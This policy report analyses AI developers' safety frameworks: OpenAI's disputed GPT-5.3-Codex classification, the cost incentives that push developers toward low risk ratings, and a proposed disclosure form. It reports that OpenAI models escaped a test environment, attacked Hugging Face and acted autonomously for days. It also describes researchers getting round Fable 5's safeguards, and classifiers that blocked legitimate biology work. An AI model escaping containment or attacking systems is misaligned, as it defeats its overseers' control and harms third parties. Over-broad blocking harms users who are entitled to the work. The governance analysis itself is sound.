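OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It did not argue that the safeguards were in place. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's system card to clarify what it meant. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement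 of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex did not demonstrate such autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

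The two sides mainly disagree about which standard applied. OpenAI's position has two weaknesses. First, it published its clarification alongside the model whose release depended on it, so the clarification is weak evidence of what the framework meant before. Second, it applied safeguards for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached High, but withheld them for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated the ability, even though OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Under the precautionary rule it used for cybersecurity, OpenAI would have had to show that the model lacked the autonomy ability before withholding those safeguards.

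The Midas Project therefore has the better argument about how a cautious developer should have read the framework. Whether OpenAI broke the law is less certain, because a court could find the wording ambiguous enough to allow OpenAI's reading. The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Enforcement since February 2026

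No ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December 2026. But the same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Johnston argued that this clearly met OpenAI's own condition of long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The attack involved newer models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, but it does make OpenAI's narrow reading a much weaker defence for its later models.

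The attack also exposed an ambiguity in the framework's highest level, Critical, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Part of the definition covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical, but Johnston acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough to meet the definition. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about whether the models had reached Critical.

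California opened a formal investigation into the attack in August. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the department served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. California sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The case centres on the July attack and later incidents, so it may not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the disputed safeguards.

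The suit does raise the broader question of whether a company's public account of its safeguards was true. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its test environments were secure and its monitoring robust, while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". No court has yet tested these allegations. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The company allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, even a regulator with subpoena power had not obtained the internal records needed to check which safeguards were running, and when.

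## Checking whether the cost of safeguards lowered the classification

A developer can keep every promise in its safety policy and still protect a model too weakly if it put the model in too low a class. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safely below a threshold. If they decided it wasn't, the company had to pay for stronger safeguards. Because a developer saves money by classifying low, an auditor needs to check whether the cost of the safeguards influenced the finding.

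### The developer's cut-off and society's

Suppose the test results for Heron, the invented model, are ambiguous. Moving it up to ASL-3 would cost its developer $50 million, with $30 million for deployment safeguards and $20 million for security. If Heron has crossed the threshold and stays at ASL-2, the developer can expect to lose $200 million through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. These figures are also invented, and the example assumes that the ASL-3 safeguards would prevent all of that harm.

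If *p* is the chance that Heron has crossed the threshold, staying at ASL-2 costs the company 200 × *p* on average. Moving up costs 50 for certain. The company therefore gains from moving up only if *p* is above 25 per cent (50 ÷ 200).

Most victims of a biological attack would have no connection with the company, so its own losses would be a small part of the total harm. If the total harm is 2,000 and the safeguards cost 50, the safeguards are worth buying when *p* is above 2.5 per cent (50 ÷ 2,000).

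| Whose losses count | Safeguards needed | Cost | Harm | Cut-off for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Deployment and security | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| The developer's | Security only | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Everyone's | Deployment and security | 50 | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Everyone's | Security only | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that Heron has crossed the threshold. Staying at ASL-2 saves the developer 50 and exposes it to an expected loss of 30, so its expected net gain is 20, but the expected loss to everyone is 300.

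Bundling the safeguards strengthens the motive to classify low. Some dangers require only security, as AI R&D-4 did in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. If security alone costs 20, the developer will move up to the higher class at a probability of 15 per cent, because its expected loss of 30 exceeds the cost. But if the higher class also requires deployment safeguards, the cost returns to 50 and the developer stays in the lower class. Anthropic's 2023 policy bundled the measures this way, so the 2024 revision, which separated them, probably weakened the motive to classify low.

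Staff at a real company probably won't write down these numbers, but the cost of safeguards can still affect which tests they choose, how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities and how they interpret a mixed result. A sincere team under pressure to release a model might put the chance at 20 per cent when a disinterested team would say 30.

### What the safeguards cost

In version 2.2, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require the work of roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. At a company of 2,000 people that would be 100 to 200 staff, although any large software company would employ some of them anyway. Much of the work is also done only once, because later models can use the systems secured for the first. The pressure to classify low should therefore be strongest for the first model that might need a new level.

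Classifiers now cost much less to run. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for two generations. The first added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries, or about one in 260. The second adds about 1 per cent and, during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, or one in 2,000.

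The saving comes from checking conversations in two stages. A probe that needs very little computing reads the signals inside the model and screens all the traffic. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. An earlier design, which ran a classifier of that kind on everything, more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but took 50 per cent more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new system, reports that the two-stage version needs a fortieth as much computing as that design. In 198,000 attempts on the new system over more than 1,700 hours, hired attackers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked across many kinds of question.

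In the Heron example, if cheaper classifiers cut the cost of deployment safeguards from 30 to 3, the whole package costs 23 and the developer's cut-off for moving up falls to 11.5 per cent. Research that makes safeguards cheaper therefore makes honest classification more likely, even if the rules stay the same.

Safeguards take computing power, but they can also block legitimate work, and may block more of it when the model is more capable. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for the general public. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier fired, a less capable model answered instead. An August update cut these biology-related switches by about 85 per cent, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education.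 Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers could not yet rely on Fable 5 for research.

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05 per cent above, because it counts whole sessions, covers other subjects such as cybersecurity, and includes requests that the company meant to block. Anthropic has acknowledged complaints from many users that the safeguards were too broad. The company reported that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but that Anthropic's classifiers were still more likely to trigger on it than on Claude Opus 5.

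Safeguards also take up staff and time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards in the month before the launch by moving people from other teams. In biology, the choice was between blocking almost everything and holding the model back for weeks or months while the classifiers improved. A developer that found such a model safely below every threshold could have sold it to biologists on the first day. The chance to do so is probably a much larger temptation than saving 1 per cent on computing.

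### Banks that estimated their own risks

The best evidence that firms skew their self-assessments when money depends on them comes from banking. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers don't repay. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A higher estimate meant the bank needed more capital.

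Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether this affected the estimates. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their sample adopted the new approach, but these were the largest and accounted for about half of the loans. They switched gradually because supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans. In the meantime, the banks reported default estimates for all their business loans, but the estimates affected their capital only in the groups that had already switched.

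This produced something close to an experiment. Two banks often lent to the same firm in the same year and both had to estimate the chance that it would default, but only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. Behn and colleagues found that estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when the capital requirement depended on them. For a typical borrower, that reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

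The lower estimates were also less accurate. In the groups where the estimates affected how much capital the banks needed, borrowers defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. The same banks' other estimates did not show this bias. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent, if they had used actual default rates for those loans.

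The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. The bias was also larger at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain.

Yet supervisors had examined and approved every model, and the banks had to check them against real defaults each year. Behn and colleagues also found no signs of crude manipulation, as banks did not suddenly cut their risk estimates when existing loans switched to the new approach. The error was worst in loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues explain this as a gradual effect of the new incentives on how well the models measured risk, which did not require fraud.

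The study strongly supports the direction of the argument, but its percentages don't apply to AI. A bank makes thousands of estimates that few outsiders look at, while an AI developer makes a handful of classifications a year, and journalists and rivals study each one. That may keep developers more honest. But borrowers default often enough to expose a bad estimate within a few years, whereas an AI model in the wrong class could go unnoticed indefinitely because it might never cause a catastrophe. German banks also needed a supervisor's approval before their models could count, while Anthropic's executives needed no approval from outside the company under version 2.2.

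### Reasons to classify high

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the cost of safeguards had lowered the classification. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Anthropic had decided to prepare the safeguards before it had the test results and had already spent much of the money when it classified the model. But that earlier decision was voluntary, and a company that cared only about cost would have waited for the results.

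A higher class can also improve a developer's image, since it suggests that the model is powerful and the company responsible. If that is worth 10 to Heron's developer, the net cost of moving up falls to 40 and the cut-off to 20 per cent. If it is worth more than 50, the company will claim the higher class even for a harmless model. OpenAI's chief executive announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity, although its system card described the rating as a precaution. He evidently did not expect the rating to put customers off.

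A developer that has installed unpopular safeguards even has a reason to stress how dangerous its model is. In the August post about biology, Anthropic told frustrated users that its assessments showed Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. This is a stronger claim than the company's formal findings, which in September still left open whether the model had reached the weapons threshold. The stronger claim also warrants some caution, because it helped to justify the blocking.

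Weak safeguards can also be expensive. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Almost three weeks of lost sales of a new flagship model adds to what a developer stands to lose from weak safeguards, which lowers its cut-off.

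These incentives work best when the public can see the danger or the safeguards. They are much weaker for the company's internal security and for models it never releases, which customers can't see. An auditor should therefore expect more pressure to classify low in those cases.

### Pressure under version 2.2

Anthropic has acknowledged that its own policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. That incentive could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. GovAI lists this problem among the company's reasons for replacing version 2.2 of the policy in February 2026.

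The higher thresholds were difficult because their safeguards were so demanding. ASL-4 security was meant to stop theft by states, and Anthropic came to believe it could not meet some of these commitments alone without prohibitive cost. Suppose the next level of safeguards would cost Heron's developer 250, while its own losses would still be 200. Its cut-off is then 250 ÷ 200, or 125 per cent, so it would lose money by moving up even if it were certain that Heron had crossed the threshold. For society, the cut-off would be 12.5 per cent. Under those conditions, a rule that leaves classification to the company depends entirely on the company's conscience.

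A developer's incentive to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold doesn't prove that the incentive affected the finding. Anthropic had thin evidence for its finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and it replaced the policy less than three weeks later. But it had already taken the measures that the threshold required, so the opposite finding would have meant little additional safeguard work. The burden of safeguards is a better explanation for a finding that a threshold was not crossed when the developer still has to build them.

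Version 3 greatly reduced what Anthropic has to do after admitting that a threshold has been crossed. Meeting the threshold for automated AI research now commits the company mainly to a list of projects, several of which were already under way, and in November 2026 it announced that the threshold had been met. We would expect this if demanding safeguards had discouraged such admissions, but one case can't establish that they did. Anthropic made the announcement in a securities filing, where leaving out a known risk could have brought legal trouble, and some investors may have regarded it as good news.

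Under the new policy, some of the pressure to give a low rating has moved to Anthropic's assessment of the industry's overall risk. If Anthropic concludes that this risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must analyse its competitors and explain its efforts to win regulation. It can avoid this work, and the need for special approval by the board and the Trust, by rating the overall risk as low. These requirements are modest compared with a pause, so the temptation to give a low rating should be smaller, but Anthropic still makes the rating itself.

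### Why separate labels are not enough

Giving the hazard and the safeguards separate labels, as biosafety does, still leaves the developer with a reason to choose a low hazard label if that label automatically determines the safeguards label. The German banks show this. A borrower's chance of default and the bank's capital requirement were separate numbers, but the estimates of default were still too low because a formula used them to set the capital requirement.

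OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also separates capability from safeguards. A dispute still arose over GPT-5.3-Codex, for which OpenAI avoided one set of safeguards by concluding that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy.

Separate labels help more when the developer can justify different safeguards for the same hazard. A biosafety committee can approve some HIV work at BSL-2 without claiming that the virus belongs in a lower risk group. An AI developer could likewise admit that a model has crossed a threshold and argue that the model needs only the security half of ASL-3. In the Heron example, that lowers the cost of an honest finding from 50 to 20.

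However, a developer may use this freedom to justify safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic's current policy has moved somewhat in that direction, since it promises less protection at the highest thresholds than the company recommends for the industry. It is still better for a developer to admit to a dangerous capability and protect it badly than to record the capability as ruled out, because regulators and customers can object to weak safeguards only if they know the capability exists.

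### Outside classifiers

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer make the finding. Anthropic wrote in version 3.1 of its policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. So far, though, outsiders have mostly commented on findings that Anthropic had already made, as METR did in its reviews.

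Under version 3.1, the organisation reviewing a Risk Report, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic staff. Reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from AI companies could still qualify, and it would have reason to worry about losing a client. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has about 30 days to comment publicly. Because a Risk Report covers models already in use, a critical review can embarrass the company but will usually come too late to affect the original classification.

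Supervisors approved the German banks' methods and the banks' risk estimates still came out low, which suggests that it isn't enough for an outsider to approve the developer's method. An independent estimate of the same risk may work better. About 0.1 per cent of the borrowers also had a credit rating from an outside agency, and Behn and colleagues found that the bias was smaller for them. They suggest that banks were reluctant to report a low figure when a supervisor could compare it with the agency's. This evidence is weak, because the group was tiny and the detailed results are unpublished, but it supports having the outside evaluator test the model and record its own finding before it sees the developer's.

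Anthropic's agreement with the US government could make this check possible. In June 2026 the company promised designated government partners early access to some models and their safeguards, so that they could run independent capability tests before a broad release. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. If Anthropic decides which models those are, it could still withhold a model from outside testers by judging that it doesn't meet that standard.

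Outsiders have biases too. An official who approves a dangerous model may take the blame for an attack, but doesn't lose any revenue by blocking a safe one. The export controls of June 2026 may be an example. Anthropic tested the reported technique on several weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it was right, the government took two models off the market over an ability that was already widely available. The fix, a new classifier, also made Fable 5 worse for ordinary programmers by flagging more harmless requests during coding and debugging.

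### Upward defaults

Another remedy is to make the developer show that a low classification is justified, as version 2.2 did. Under such a rule, Heron's developer would have to move up from ASL-2 unless it could show that the chance was below 2.5 per cent. If it believed the chance was 15 per cent, it would have to move up, even though staying would save money.

A default of this kind also encourages good testing, because a company that wants to avoid the safeguards has to develop tests that can rule out the danger. Without the default, it could run a few easy tests and keep the low class.

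The weak point of this default is the decision about whether the company has shown enough, which the same two executives made under version 2.2. They could not simply dismiss doubtful evidence as irrelevant, but they could still judge it sufficient. The company therefore needs to set a standard of evidence before testing, and preferably have an outsider apply it. Version 2.2 also had an opposite default, under which a model needed no further testing if it was not "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model, so an auditor should check that comparison as carefully as the tests themselves.

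Defaulting upward also leads to over-classification, and much of the burden falls on legitimate users. Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the first weapons threshold remained unresolved for at least sixteen months, and the classifiers ran the whole time. Fable 5 shows a way to limit this burden. Anthropic began with very broad blocking, took advice from internal and external experts, rewrote the rules defining harmless questions in more detail, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous questions. The strict start also let the company release the model earlier. When the alternative is a delay of months, a developer may lose less by adopting strong safeguards.

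### Warning signs of under-classification

An auditor can rarely know what the people who made a classification were thinking, but can look for patterns that cost pressure would produce, though each pattern can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The company describes the model as more capable elsewhere than in its safety finding | German banks charged more interest on loans that they rated as safe | Advertising exaggerates, or concerns a different ability |
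| Staff recheck only the results that point to a higher class | Anthropic went back to the five survey respondents whose answers suggested that Opus 4.6 might soon replace a junior researcher | Those respondents had misunderstood the question |
| The company takes precautions for one threshold but demands proof for another | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, but not as having long-range autonomy | The evidence for the second ability was much weaker |
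| The company explains or changes a rule when a model is about to fall under it | OpenAI published its reading of the autonomy condition alongside GPT-5.3-Codex | The new model exposed a real ambiguity |
| Testers leave out basic ways of drawing out abilities | Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some tests had omitted step-by-step prompting | An oversight, which the company then reported |
| The safeguards for the higher class were not ready on the day of the decision | Heron's developer, had it dismissed its ambiguous results in April | The model really was below the threshold |

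The first sign is often the easiest to check from outside. If a company tells investors that its model can do the work of a research team but tells regulators that the model can't replace a junior researcher, the company has to explain the difference. To check the last sign, an auditor needs internal records, especially the planned release date, the date the safeguards were ready, and every dated draft of the capability report. A finding that changed from "not ruled out" to "ruled out" between drafts without new test results would be a serious concern.

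A regulator could also adapt Behn and colleagues' method by collecting, over several years, the developer's and an independent evaluator's findings for the same models and thresholds. Occasional disagreements would mean little, because the tests are difficult and experts differ. But suppose the developer's findings were consistently lower than the evaluator's where a higher finding would have required new safeguards, and about the same where the safeguards were already in place. The cost of the safeguards would then be the most likely reason.

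## Writing a statement that keeps capability and protection apart

A regulator can compare findings across models and years only if developers record them in a consistent form. Someone drafting a policy, contract or law can keep a single label such as ASL-3, ask for separate entries on capability and protection, or drop levels and ask the developer to argue that the risk is contained. Anthropic has tried all three to some extent since 2023.

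### Keeping one label

The label "ASL-3" is short enough for a headline, and a reader who knows nothing about virology can see that 3 is more serious than 2. It also links a model's danger to the safeguards its developer must have in place. Once a developer accepts that a model needs ASL-3, anyone can ask whether those safeguards are ready, and the developer will find it awkward to release the model before they are.

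Anthropic credits this link with getting safeguards built. When it replaced the scheme in February 2026, it explained that it had wanted the RSP to be an "internal forcing function". Requiring safeguards for launching or training new models was meant to show a large and growing staff how much safeguards mattered. Anthropic judged that this had worked. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers for its models' input and output text, and it implemented the whole standard at a reasonable cost.

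OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the approach within months of the first RSP, adopting broadly similar frameworks. Some companies also built classifiers for biological weapons much like Anthropic's. GovAI counts eleven other companies with such frameworks and considers the frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Anthropic was assessing its own policy, and nobody can know what it would have built without the rule. Its account is still plausible, because ASL-3 made the next model's release a deadline for engineers. The account gives less support for using one term for both models and safeguards. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy had defined ASLs as safeguards alone for seven months, and the deadline still worked. The pressure came from the rule that a model needed stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show it didn't.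 A drafter can keep that rule and still record the finding about the model separately from the safeguards.

### Publishing separate entries

Separate entries are most clearly needed when a developer sells one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. A single label for the deployment safeguards would be wrong for one of the products. With separate entries, both products have the same capability finding and only the deployment entry differs.

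Anthropic already separates capability from protection in places. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires each Risk Report to discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the relevant thresholds and, where applicable, whether it is meeting the matching safeguard standards. The February 2026 Risk Report assesses the risks from models under ASL-2 protections and models under ASL-3 protections separately, and another section compares Anthropic's position with its industry-wide recommendations.

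Separate entries also make it easier to notice when a developer's findings don't agree. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", which concern known chemical and biological weapons. But its shorter summary for the same model left the question open, and three weeks later Anthropic said only that it was "treating" Claude Opus 5.5 as having those capabilities. The policy calls for the same safeguards under all three wordings, so a safeguards label would not have revealed the discrepancy. With a separate capability entry, whoever filled it in would have to choose between "crossed" and "not ruled out".

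Listing capabilities and safeguards separately can lose what made the single label useful, which was the duty to match safeguards to capabilities. "CB-1 capabilities, expanded biological safeguards" describes a model fairly well, but a reader can't tell from it whether those safeguards are enough. The statement therefore also needs an entry for the required safeguard standard.

### Asking for an argument

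Since version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic has asked developers of future models for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It explains that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. It found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to state what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address.

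Anthropic's experience assessing the risk of biological weapons was also a reason against using levels. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

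The ambiguity undermined one of the original purposes of the levels. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had reached a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its case was weak because it couldn't say whether its models had crossed the threshold. The levels still worked inside the company, where doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards.

An argument can also expose mistakes that a list of controls would hide. A developer making an argument has to explain why its classifier would stop the attackers it is worried about, rather than just report that it has one, and an outsider can check the explanation for missing steps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report, not the presentation of its evidence, for missing the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before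 fully automating it. The objection was useful because the determination Anthropic announced in November rested on faster progress, not full automation.

Anthropic's complaint about rigid lists is a good reason to avoid detailed lists, but not to abandon levels. Lists can go out of date. A rule that required a powerful classifier on every exchange, for example, would have forbidden Anthropic's cheaper two-stage system. But a level can require a result, such as resisting theft by criminal groups, and leave the choice of controls to the developer. Anthropic had already moved in this direction in October 2024, when it rewrote its ASL-3 requirements to be "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

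The ambiguity of the thresholds is a better reason, although asking for arguments doesn't remove that ambiguity. Under version 3.4, a developer still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold before knowing which argument to make.

Anthropic concedes that arguments create their own problem, because developers may have "very different" views of good risk assessment and mitigation. Readers can disagree just as much. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the eight claims about misalignment in the August Risk Report. He rejects the claim about safeguards against pervasive, unknown misalignment, reasoning that a company is unlikely to have guarded against something it failed to detect. He also rejects the claim that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, but still agrees that the overall risk should be rated "low". The policy has no rule for how many claims can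 fail before the conclusion fails too, so another reader could accept the same objections and reject the rating.

The August report is 186 pages long, and few customers or legislators will read it. An argument also puts less pressure on a company than a promise does. GovAI expects a milder reaction if Anthropic released a model despite publishing a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptably high than if it broke a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as one from specific commitments to aspirational goals.

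GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively to the new policy, but later decided that being honest about a company's limits was better than making commitments it would not keep. That is a good reason to use arguments for future models, whose safeguards nobody can list yet. For existing models, the developer knows which safeguards it has applied, so it can publish separate entries for capability and protection and use the argument to support them.

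### A short form

The form below covers one model and one threshold. The finding should be "ruled out", "not ruled out", "crossed" or "not assessed". The date matters for both the finding and the protections. Under "known gaps", the developer lists the attackers, users and access routes that the safeguards don't cover. If it has relevant unpublished information, it should write "not public", because readers could take a blank to mean that there is nothing to report.

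A regulator may need to list a second document under "policy version". Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the RSP's version number may not be enough to identify the rules that bind the company.

For Claude Opus 4, the finding comes from Anthropic's explanation of its precautionary decision, the security entry from its report on activating ASL-3, and the deployment entry from a separate account of its safeguards against misuse.

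| Field | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Threshold | CBRN-3: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training |
| Finding | Not ruled out. Not public: the list of abilities that would count; the results of nuclear and radiological tests |
| Date | 22 May 2025. Not public: when Anthropic made the capability decision |
| Policy version | RSP 2.2 |
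| Required standard | ASL-3 Deployment Standard and ASL-3 Security Standard, as a precaution |
| Deployment protection | Classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful information; later scans for jailbreaks; rewards for reporting jailbreaks; outside firms that watch forums and black markets |
| Security protection | Limits on outgoing data; controls on staff software and system changes; two-person authorisation. Not public: how many staff can get access to systems that process the weights |
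| Known gaps | Theft by states, or by employees with access to those systems; vetted users exempt from the classifiers |

Anthropic vetted the exempt users by hand, checking that their organisations were legitimate, complied with its policies and had good information security. The exemption belongs under "known gaps" even if the vetting was thorough, because a reader would otherwise assume that the classifiers covered everyone.

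A table for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, needs a column for each weapons threshold. The findings and deployment entries come from the model's system card.

| Field | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones |
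| Finding | Not ruled out; Anthropic treats the model as having crossed it | Ruled out, partly because the model shares several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1 |
| Date | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Policy version | RSP 3.4 | RSP 3.4 |
| Required standard | ASL-3 protections or stronger | Nothing beyond CB-1 |
| Deployment protection | Expanded biological safeguards, as on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | The same |
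| Security protection | ASL-3 security controls, which the RSP promises to maintain. Not public: sensitive details | The same |
| Known gaps | Theft by states | If the finding is wrong, security may be weaker than the industry-wide recommendation, which is roughly RAND SL4 |

Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had not crossed CB-2, but the model's expanded safeguards look much like the wider coverage Anthropic plans for models that do. Readers can see this in the CB-2 column but couldn't from "ASL-3" alone. Anthropic seems to have left itself a margin in case the finding was wrong.

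The security entry is the least satisfactory because it repeats a promise from the policy without confirming what was in place on 22 September. The August Risk Report describes Anthropic's safeguards as of 15 July, before Opus 5.5 came out. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, and someone checking the form should then replace the promise with the safeguards that report describes.

### Misreadings that the form prevents

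The Opus 4 form gives the finding as "not ruled out", so a reader can't easily conclude that Anthropic had found the model dangerous. The policy version shows which definition of ASL-3 Security applies, including the exclusion of insiders, which Anthropic had widened eight days earlier. A bank looking for protection against hackers can see that the entry concerns weapons and that the bank needs another form.

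The date prevents a reader from relying on safeguards that have since changed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported an update that narrowed the model's biology blocks two months after release. A form from launch day would have described much broader blocking than users encountered in August.

Findings go out of date too. On 22 September, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace its research staff, and that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Seven weeks later, the company announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. A form for Opus 5.5 would still be accurate for its date, but the November determination would need a separate form with the company as its subject.

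### Misreadings that survive

The form can't make a vague threshold precise. Outsiders still have to guess how much help is "significant", or when a model can replace a scarce expert. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not reached CB-2, but asked what result would have changed the decision. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, but no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a cutoff set in advance, a reader can't tell whether 20 days or a score of 5 would have been enough to reach CB-2. Entering "ruled out" on the form would therefore make the judgement look more exact than it was.

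The research threshold has a similar problem. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count as met if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The same evidence could lead to different findings under the old and new wording, which is another reason to record the policy version.

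The statement also doesn't show when the evidence for a finding is weak. Anthropic held its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and its finding for Opus 5.5 depends partly on a comparison with that model. None of the four possible findings records this uncertainty. It would be better to link each finding to the full test results and any outside review than to add a ninth field summarising the evidence. The developer would write that summary, and Anthropic's account of its staff survey for Opus 4.6 shows how a summary can make evidence look stronger than it is.

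Marking details as "not public" tells readers what they are missing, but they can't check those details. They also can't learn about a gap that the developer hasn't noticed. For example, contractors' conversations had no biological weapons classifiers for eleven months. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access, and that outside vendors had vetted them, often without checks that could have stopped even an attacker at the CB-1 level. That made the gap more serious than the exemption for vetted users. An honest form for Opus 4 would have omitted the gap in May 2025, because Anthropic didn't know about it.

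A developer therefore has to correct old forms when it finds such a gap. Version 3.4 of the RSP is a starting point because it requires each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy cases, including temporary ones, where safeguards differed from the previous report's description. For Opus 4, Anthropic could add the missing classifiers under "known gaps", with the dates they were off, and keep the original entry visible so readers can see what customers had been told.

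### Length, disclosure and when one label is enough

The Opus 4 form takes about 150 words, while "an ASL-3 model" takes three. The RSP now has four thresholds, so a developer with five models would need 20 forms, or roughly 3,000 words, and more if its products have different safeguards. A company that already publishes a 186-page Risk Report could manage this, and it could write less by covering similar models together.

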